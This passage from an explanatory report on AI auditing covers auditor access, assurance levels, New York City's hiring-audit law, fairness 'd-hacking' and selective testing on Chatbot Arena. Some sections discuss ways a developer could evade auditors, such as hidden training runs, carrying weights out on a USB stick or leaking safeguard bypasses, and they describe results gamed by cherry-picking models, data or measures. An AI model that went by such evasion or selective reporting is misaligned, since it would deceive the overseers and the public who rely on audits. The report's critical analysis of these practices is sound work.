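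Records are less reliable if the firm removes some of them or disguises them before sharing. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated this with two models, which predicted whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend and who had public health insurance in New York State. The parole model labelled Black people as likely reoffenders more often than white people, by 7 percentage points. In more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, this gap was reversed, so the model appeared to label white people as likely reoffenders more often. The simulations also retrained the model on different parts of the data, which adds variation, so an auditor of one fixed system is probably less likely to see a reversed gap.

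Removing even one important input before the auditor ran the model could hide a large disparity between groups. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, gave worse results. It understated every disparity that existed, and one method of generating it made the groups look equal even when they weren't.

Differential privacy, in which the firm adds random noise to its group totals so that nobody can work out an individual's record, worked much better. With more than 5,000 people, Zaccour and colleagues could add a lot of noise and still estimate the gap reliably, though they could add less with samples of 1,000. A firm that cites privacy can therefore usually share noisy totals, and auditors should be wary if it offers synthetic records instead. But auditors generally need the individual records to investigate why a gap exists.

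For AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, the equivalent is a log of their instructions and actions. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a business that uses another company's model typically holds such logs but not the weights. Auditors can use the logs to reconstruct an incident even if the system has since changed. But they cover only situations that have arisen, and the auditor has to trust that they are complete.

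### Interviews with staff

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people above all. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), he told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because the auditor can't get anything done.

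Employees can point an auditor to the documents that matter and explain how the company really makes decisions, such as whether managers waive safety checks when a deadline is close. But they may misremember, know only their own part of the work or fear for their jobs, so auditors have to compare their accounts with records. Interviews are also poor evidence of how a model behaves, because even its developers may not know about a fault.

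Spending more time with staff can compromise an auditor's independence. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who share an office and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't solve this.

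### Why firms limit access

Many firms worry about competitors. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) links growing secrecy about data and model design to the race between AI companies, and notes that this secrecy pushes auditors towards black-box methods. Privacy is also a concern, since hiring and health records contain personal data that the law protects.

Deeper access also carries security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could misuse a version of a model without safeguards, or leak ways to get around the safeguards on other versions. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can help someone work out its size and design.

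Firms have another motive for limiting auditors' access, which they are less likely to mention. Casper and colleagues point out that closer scrutiny could expose poor performance or careless risk management, and so damage a firm's reputation or make it legally liable. They also report that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, made what they call an unsubstantiated claim that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

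Several arrangements can reduce the legitimate risks of giving auditors access. Auditors can send their tests through a controlled interface to the firm's servers, so the model's weights stay there. They can read sensitive documents in a secure room on site, under a confidentiality agreement, and use accounts that expire after the audit. Financial auditors already work under strict confidentiality terms. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because rival developers regularly try to recruit them. But they admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible enough for a rigorous audit and fully secure.

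Access arrangements have to protect the audit as well as the firm. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the firm can't watch the tests, so that it can't train its system to pass them. Auditors also need enough time, and under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

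Firms can also use confidentiality to hide bad results. A firm may have good reason to remove instructions for defeating its safeguards from a public report, but Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". One remedy is for auditors to assume the worst when a firm refuses access without adequate justification. The firm can then keep the information secret, but it can't get a positive opinion on what it withheld. This approach resembles Cen and Alur's presumption of non-compliance, and Brundage and colleagues say it is established practice in other fields.

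### The four AI Assurance Levels

Because access varies so much, an auditor's conclusion means little unless readers know what the auditor was allowed to see. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading AI companies. A level describes how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

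| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks of mostly black-box testing, with some internal information | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months of work with some model internals, extensive documents and interviews | That the parts sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results |
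| AAL-3 (high) | Several years of white-box access and monitoring, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; major training runs that the company didn't disclose |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks on hardware and software, with unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody is using an evasion method unknown to the system's designers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

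Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. AAL-1 is a low bar, and they acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count work at that level as an audit.

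Some claims don't need a high assurance level. To check a hiring tool's impact ratio, an auditor needs only complete decision records. But it is hard to know that the records are complete, and much harder for a whole AI company, where someone could disable a safety feature with a small change or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now, largely because auditors would have to show that nothing of this kind had happened.

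Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking how a company uses its computing power, to make a large training run hard to hide, and paying whistleblowers. The checks would also have to run continuously, because a company could make a harmful change the day after an inspection. But continuous checks could expose the secrets that firms want to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial solution because they let a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else, but they still take too much computation for practical use at scale. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with significant investment, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, though they called both dates uncertain.

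## Who decides what is tested: New York City's hiring audits

An auditor with full access still needs to know which calculations to run, on whose data, and what would count as a bad result. New York City's law on hiring software specifies the calculations, but it largely lets employers, software vendors and auditors choose the data, and it sets no pass mark. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms.

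### What an employer must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion in the city. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Before using it, they must post a summary of the audit results on their website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that the tool will be used.

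Employers must have their hiring software audited, even though most lease it from a vendor. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere. A vendor may arrange an audit for its customers, but an employer that relies on that audit remains responsible.

The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, and the city has no list of approved auditors. Roughly the same arrangement produced false reports in Gujarat, where, unlike in New York, auditors needed certification.

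If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. The published summary must give these figures, the number of applicants in each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

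The median is a convenient cut-off, but few employers are likely to use it, so the required calculation can miss disparities in whom they select. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the required calculation gives an impact ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, it selects 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

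No audit result counts as a failure under Local Law 144. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". The city's rules include an invented sample audit with very low impact ratios. In it, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that result and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. The employer might still breach federal, state or city discrimination law, but the department doesn't enforce those laws and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

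The law relies on publicity. In theory, applicants will avoid employers with biased tools, and employers will demand fairer software from vendors. But applicants have no general right to have a person assess them instead. They also can't tell whether a person would be fairer, because the law doesn't require employers to publish the same figures for human decisions.

### When the law covers a tool

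A tool counts under the city's rules only if it uses machine learning or a similar technique and "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The employer must do at least one of the following:

- rely on the tool's output alone
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors

Two employers can therefore have different legal duties even if they use the same software and it is equally biased at both firms. Suppose one employer decides whom to interview by giving 40% of the weight to the tool's score and 30% each to work experience and a writing test. The score outweighs each of the other criteria, so the employer needs an audit. A second employer gives each of the three a third of the weight, so it needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

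Each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. The law doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job. It also doesn't cover a scoring formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) describe how the definition came about, drawing on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts and on 46 public comments on a late draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" condition, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied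 to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers were not neutral observers, because they had submitted comments for civil society groups.

One argument for the condition is that it may encourage employers to rely less on automated scores. But it also means that whether the law covers an employer depends on how the employer uses the scores internally, which outsiders can't see. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns data about applicants into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it. Outsiders would still have to find out which employers had such a system, but not how much weight each employer gave it.

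### Null compliance

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues organised 155 students at Cornell University to look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

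| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without job openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Most of the employers were sampled because they had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

About 95% of the employers published no audit, but nobody outside these firms knows how many of them used a tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a firm with no published audit is breaking the law or is outside its scope. Researchers can count the employers that have published an audit, but they can't calculate what share of covered employers have complied.

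The paper lists possible reasons for a missing report or notice. Some of them are innocent:

- The employer doesn't use this kind of software.
- It uses the software in a way that the law really doesn't cover.
- It has posted the report properly, but the searchers missed it.
- It sends notices to applicants by email or post, which the rules allow. This would explain a missing notice but not a missing report.

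In other cases, the employer would be in breach, though not always in bad faith:

- It doesn't know about the law.
- It is using the tool while it waits for an auditor.
- It has wrongly decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It has put the report where applicants are unlikely to find it.
- It has seen the results and decided not to publish them.

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry told the researchers that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several audit providers also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

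Employers with a low ratio have a reason not to publish it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, though they note the law is unclear whether the city could also count each applicant or job posting. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs.

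The researchers also emailed the employers to ask about missing reports, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law didn't apply to them. They may all be right, but outsiders can't check. Two others supplied an audit report, and one had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply, though it used them elsewhere.

### Whose data the auditors used

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 116 audits, in 44 published reports, that the research team could find by early November 2024. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team has published its data and code for others to check. Collecting the audits took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public register. Some employers had also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same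 web address.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, or records of how the tool had assessed real candidates. Another 16% used test data, meaning any other data, and 9% didn't make clear which they used.

An employer may rely on historical data pooled from several employers that use the same tool, if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The other employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose a small employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. A larger employer uses the same tool to select 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. Together they select 550 of 1,100 men and 530 of 1,100 women, a ratio of 0.96, and the small employer may post that figure as its own audit result. This can happen in practice, since the pymetrics tool passed the four-fifths rule overall but not in every position.

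Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, the bank Citizens and the retailer Burlington. Data pooled across employers could explain this, but the reports didn't make the reason clear.

The rules allow test data only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no threshold for significance, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from. Some audits used a standard Python function to give made-up applicants random scores. With enough applicants, random scores will put about half of every group above the median, whatever the real tool does. Another audit used test data that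 produced identical selection rates for every group. These audits may satisfy the rules on test data, but it is doubtful that they satisfy the law itself, which calls for "testing of an automated employment decision tool".

Even with real records, an employer can influence the result by choosing which to supply. The department lets employers limit the data to a region or period if the audit explains why. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Auditors also struggled to get data from vendors, who cited trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. The law doesn't require vendors to cooperate, so the employer and its auditor have to persuade them.

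### What the published ratios mean

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. When they looked separately at each audit's results by sex, by race and by the two combined, 23% of these sets of results included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by enough to break the four-fifths rule. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

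The 53% can't be compared directly with the nine low ratios in 386 from the earlier study, because the two figures count different things. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. At least three of these should be 1.0, because the group with the highest selection rate in each set is compared with itself. If each of the other 20 had an independent 2% chance of falling below 0.8, about a third of audits would include at least one low ratio. Some groups are also very small, so a low ratio somewhere in a report is weak evidence that a tool is biased.

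Auditors also disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Under the rules, they should divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of audits contained one that did. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants, 45% of Black applicants and 60% of a small third group. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.9 when they are compared with white applicants, but it falls to 0.75, below the threshold, when they are compared with the most selected group.

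Most of the audits with ratios above 1 came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, which described its method in the reports. In the only other case, the auditor seems to have ignored groups that made up less than 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group. The rules let auditors leave such groups out of the impact ratios, so it is unclear whether this was a breach.

Some vendors and auditors claimed more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any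 point.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, information on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more than half. Applicants may decline to give it, and some employers don't ask. Groves and colleagues report that some clients didn't collect it and wrongly believed that this made bias impossible.

Auditors may not fill the gaps by guessing. They have to leave these people out of the calculations and report how many there were. But the missing people could change the result, and Gerchick and colleagues worked out by how much. They assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to a single group, and then calculated that group's selection rate twice, as if the tool had rejected all of them and as if it had selected all of them:

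- lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)
- highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

Suppose that a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and that another 50 applicants are of unknown sex. The published impact ratio for women would be 0.8. The method treats all 50 as women and keeps the men's rate at 0.50:

- lowest: 40/150 = 0.27, and 0.27/0.50 gives a ratio of 0.53
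- highest: 90/150 = 0.60, and 0.60/0.50 gives a ratio of 1.2

The true ratio could therefore be well below the four-fifths threshold, or the tool could have favoured women.

When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, the lowest possible value was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. That share is an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone with missing information belongs to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is very unlikely. Under a milder assumption, that these people are divided between groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%. In the example, 25 of the 50 would then be women. If the men's rate stays at 0.50, the women's ratio would lie between 0.64 and 1.04.

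The milder assumption may be too generous, because people who decline to state their race or sex may differ from those who do. Keeping the other group's rate fixed also makes the range too narrow. If 25 of the unknown applicants were women whom the tool selected and 25 were men whom it rejected, the women's ratio would be 1.3.

An easy improvement would be to publish how many of these applicants the tool selected, which the auditor can usually find out. If the report stated that the tool had selected 20 of the 50, the ratio would be lowest if only the 30 rejected applicants were counted as women, and highest if only the 20 selected ones were. With the men's rate still fixed, the range would narrow to between 0.62 and 1.0.

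### Breaches and permitted choices

Many of the weaknesses in these audits don't break any rule, so stricter enforcement alone wouldn't remove them.

| Practice | Position under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Not publishing the date when the employer began using the tool (researchers couldn't identify it in 86% of audits) | Breach |
| Guessing applicants' race or sex, for example from their names | Breach |
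| Using another department of the same employer as the "independent" auditor | Breach |
| Dividing by the rate of a group other than the most selected one | Breach, unless the 2% exception applies |
| Using test data despite having enough historical data | Breach, but the auditor decides what is enough |
| Pooling data from employers with different kinds of jobs | Allowed, if the employer contributes its data or is a new user |
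| Leaving out the ratios of groups below 2% of the data | Allowed, if the auditor gives a reason and reports the group's size and rate |
| Leaving out applicants of unknown race or sex | Allowed, if the report gives their number |
| Continuing to use a tool with a low impact ratio | Allowed, though discrimination law may forbid it |

Auditors told Groves and colleagues that applicants' race or sex was still being guessed. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because about half the US population is male. Some companies also did early audits in-house, reasoning that another department would count as independent.

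The 2% exception has a practical justification, since a ratio based on a handful of people is unreliable. But the groups it excludes are mostly Indigenous, including Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. In the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, about 20% of the impact ratios were missing because of the exception.

### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

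Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. One company can commit several breaches, so the 17 may involve fewer than 17 companies. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which conducted most of the audits with ratios above 1, so they have an interest in how strictly the city interprets the rules.

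Both checks covered only companies that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had already found to have published an audit, so they provide no evidence about employers that publish no audit, the group in which null compliance arises.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, but few people complained. An applicant who never receives a notice may not know that an employer used a tool, let alone that the tool needed an audit. People who tried to complain could also fail to reach the department, as happened with 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's 311 helpline. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

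The department had a formal workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it didn't use the workbook or consult the office when it assessed potential violations. The Comptroller concluded that the law lets the department investigate on its own initiative, and that the department rarely did so. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives it no such power.

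The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations among employers that publish nothing. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential breaches the Comptroller had found.

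The department has since become more aggressive in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, attributes this to more money and staff and to a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. It is less clear that the change has reached hiring software. An August briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still treated the Comptroller's review as the main development under Local Law 144, and no fine under the law seems to have become public by early December. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

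## Choosing the model, data and measure after seeing results

A firm can mislead people about its system without publishing a false number by testing many models, on many samples and with many measures, and reporting only the combination that came out best. New York City's rules make this possible because employers and vendors can largely choose which records the auditor uses.

Scientists call a similar practice *p-hacking*. A researcher who analyses the same data in enough ways will eventually find something that looks statistically significant, and can publish that result alone. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes the equivalent in fairness testing, called discrimination-hacking or "d-hacking". A firm searches, deliberately or by mistake, through models until one looks fair on the data at hand, but that model may not be fair to people outside the data. *Fairness Hacking*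 (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) points out that scientists usually want a significant result, while a firm testing for discrimination usually wants to find no significant difference. A critic of the firm may want to find a significant difference, and can search for one in the same way.

### Twenty models

Suppose a vendor trains 20 equally accurate versions of a hiring tool, each with a true parity gap of 5 percentage points in favour of men. The vendor measures each gap with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 3 points, which is roughly what a sample of 560 men and 560 women would give if the tool selected half of them.

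To show a gap of 1 point or less, a model's result must fall at least 4 points below the truth. The chance of this is about 9% for any one model. If the errors are independent, the chance that it happens to at least one of the 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.091)²⁰ ≈ 0.85

The vendor therefore has about an 85% chance of finding a model that seems to treat men and women almost equally, or even to favour women. It can truthfully publish that model's result and leave out the other 19.

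In practice the chance is lower, because the models are related and the vendor usually tests them on the same people. If the sample happens to include unusually strong women, the measured gap shrinks for every model. The chance of at least one such result falls to about 49% if the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 22% if the correlation is 0.9. If all 20 models made identical decisions, it would be 9%, the same as for a single model.

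A fresh sample exposes the problem because the winning model's luck doesn't carry over, so its expected gap among new applicants is 5 points again. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the standard error would be 1 point, and the measured gap would fall between about 3 and 7 points 95% of the time. This check works only if the vendor has to accept the first fresh result, because a vendor that can keep drawing new samples until the model passes can get lucky again.

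### Choosing the data

Black and colleagues used two real datasets, Boston mortgage applications and German credit records, to show how much the choice of sample can matter. They trained four common types of model, using software meant to reduce the parity gap between men and women. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. The table compares the average gaps with the gaps on the one split where logistic regression looked best.

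| Data and model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on logistic regression's best split |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston mortgages** | | |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| **German credit** | | |
| Logistic regression | 9.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Decision tree | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Random forest | 8.6 | 3.6 |
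| Support vector machine | 8.1 | 5.0 |

On the Boston data, logistic regression had about twice the average gap of any other model, yet a lender that published only the best split could present it as the fairest of the four. The German result is less striking than the 0.8 suggests, because the four models barely differed on average. Each split also changed the training data, so a lender choosing a split would be choosing a model as well as a test sample. The experiment shows that d-hacking is easy, but it didn't measure how often firms do it.

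A firm can also choose where to test. When Black and colleagues trained and tested models on mortgage data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, the random forest looked fairest, with a gap of 1.0 point. In a more rural area nearby, its gap was 5.9 points, and the support vector machine had a smaller gap of 2.7 points. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. All four gaps also grew when the researchers trained models on income data from California and applied them in Tennessee. A fresh sample from Suffolk County or California would not have revealed these increases, so the test data has to come from the places where customers will use the system.

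### Choosing the groups

Meding and Hagendorff distinguish between changing the groups in an analysis, which they call "intra-metric" fairness hacking, and changing the measure, which they call "inter-metric". For example, suppose that a tool selects:

- 60 of 100 white men
- 40 of 100 white women
- 40 of 100 Black men
- 60 of 100 Black women

A hiring tool might select half of the men and half of the women, and half of the white and half of the Black applicants. A firm that reports sex and race separately can then truthfully claim an impact ratio of 1.0 for both. But if it compares all four combinations of sex and race, the ratio for white women and Black men could still be 0.67. New York City requires the combined figures, while the pymetrics auditors had agreed not to examine them.

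Differences between groups can also arise by chance. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no characteristics and an algorithm that was unbiased with respect to all of these characteristics. There were still large gaps between groups for some characteristics and none for others, so both a critic and a defender of the algorithm could have found an example to cite.

Statisticians usually address this problem by demanding stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Meding and Hagendorff applied it to a model that predicted people's use of medical care, using survey data with 134 yes-or-no characteristics. On one measure, the model's results differed by 12.1 points between racial groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. Correcting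 for 134 comparisons widened the interval to between −9.3 and 33.4, so the difference was no longer significant.

A firm could exploit this correction by adding enough irrelevant groups to the analysis to make a real racial gap look like chance. An auditor who had planned to examine only race would have no reason to correct for 133 other characteristics, such as whether people were widowed. Choosing the groups before the test is therefore safer than relying on a correction afterwards.

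### Choosing the measure

Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified for a job. A tool selects 50 men, 45 of them qualified, and 50 women, only 25 of them qualified. The selection rates are equal, so the parity gap is zero. But the tool selects 90% of the qualified men and only 50% of the qualified women. The firm can report the parity gap of zero and leave out the 40-point difference between qualified men and qualified women.

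In the medical survey data, Meding and Hagendorff found that four of 12 fairness measures indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. They seem to have counted only the direction of each difference, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The measures also assess different things, and people can disagree in good faith about which one matters, as ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS did.

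Developers have a similar choice when they report safety tests. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in 5% of attempts to trick it. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could publish either figure, and both would be accurate, but the 5% figure understates the risk if attackers can keep trying.

A favorable choice of measure is harder to detect than a lucky sample because repeating the test with new data gives a similar result. For example, the hiring tool's parity gap would still be about zero with new applicants.

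### How the law treats flukes

US discrimination law already guards against chance results, but mainly when someone accuses a firm of discrimination. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. Black and colleagues explain how such a case proceeds:

1. The person suing shows that the practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The firm can dispute the statistics or show that the practice is necessary for its business.
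3. Even a necessary practice is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same goal.

At the first step, courts generally look for both practical and statistical significance, in line with the EEOC's 1978 guidelines. Courts also consider whether the comparison group is sensible and whether the practice caused the disparity.

Black and colleagues argue that a firm claiming to be fair should face comparable scrutiny. They reviewed US federal guidance on AI from 2022 to 2024 and found requests for robust evidence of performance and safety, but little about whether fairness results were robust, apart from some calls for continued monitoring.

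In the twenty-model example, a rejected applicant who measured the true gap of 5 points, with a standard error of 3, would not have a statistically significant result, but the vendor could use a sample of the same size to advertise a gap of 1 point. If the vendor had to publish a 95% confidence interval, it would run from about −5 to 7 points, which includes the true gap. Even that interval would be too reassuring, because it does not account for the other 19 models.

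### When searching is the right thing to do

The best defence of trying many models is that the law encourages it. If a lender trains only one model, it may miss an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups, and could lose a lawsuit for not looking for it. Models with nearly the same accuracy can produce quite different results for different groups, so a lender may be able to use a fairer one with very little loss of accuracy. Black and colleagues agree that firms should take advantage of this. A rule that discouraged firms from trying many models would probably leave many applicants worse off.

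The twenty-model example is a worst case because no model is truly better than another. Suppose instead that the true gaps average 5 points and vary as much as the measurement errors do. A model with a measured gap of 1 point would then have a true gap of about 3 points on average. The vendor would be right to use that model, but advertising a gap of 1 point would probably understate the true gap.

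In an honest search, the firm picks a model using one set of data, measures the gap on data that played no part in the choice, and publishes the new figure even if it is disappointing. It chooses the groups and the measure before the search, for reasons it can defend, and discloses how many models it tried. Presenting the winning model's score as though the firm had tested only one model misleads readers, whether the firm is careless or dishonest.

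### Private tests before a public ranking

AI developers can make the same kind of selection before a public ranking. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. The operator converts the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. Developers have good reason to care about the ranking, although it isn't an audit.

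*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some developers tested several unreleased models on the site and made only their preferred one public. The researchers sampled 5,864 pairings between January and March 2025 and identified the private models by asking each model who had made it. They counted 27 from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the developer with 27 private models then made one public, which ranked second. The study used data and models from Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking.

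The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. To find out how large a gain was possible, they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

In its reply, Arena said that the difference between the identical copies' scores was within the margin of error. This is true, but a developer that picks its best score benefits from those errors. The margins suggest a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

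Arena had a stronger objection to the study's estimate of how much developers could gain. The paper put the simulated gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argued that the result depended entirely on how widely the researchers had assumed the scores would vary. Arena ran its own simulation using real votes and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is the more credible estimate of the gain from luck alone, and that gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

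The note also distinguishes picking a lucky score from picking a better model, and argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a model can be better at winning votes on Arena without being better at much else. The researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. With 70% Arena data, its win rate against another model on a set of Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored the answers to the Arena questions, so the result might not apply to the ranking.

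Llama 4 is a clearer example of tailoring. Willison (2025) quotes the operator as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its ranked entry was a customised model optimised for human preference. The operator then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. Collecting new votes can correct a score that was high by chance, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a model built to please voters.

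### What Arena changed

Arena denied favouring large developers or keeping its policy secret, and said that anyone could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, had indeed published rules for testing unreleased models anonymously and sharing the results privately with their developers.

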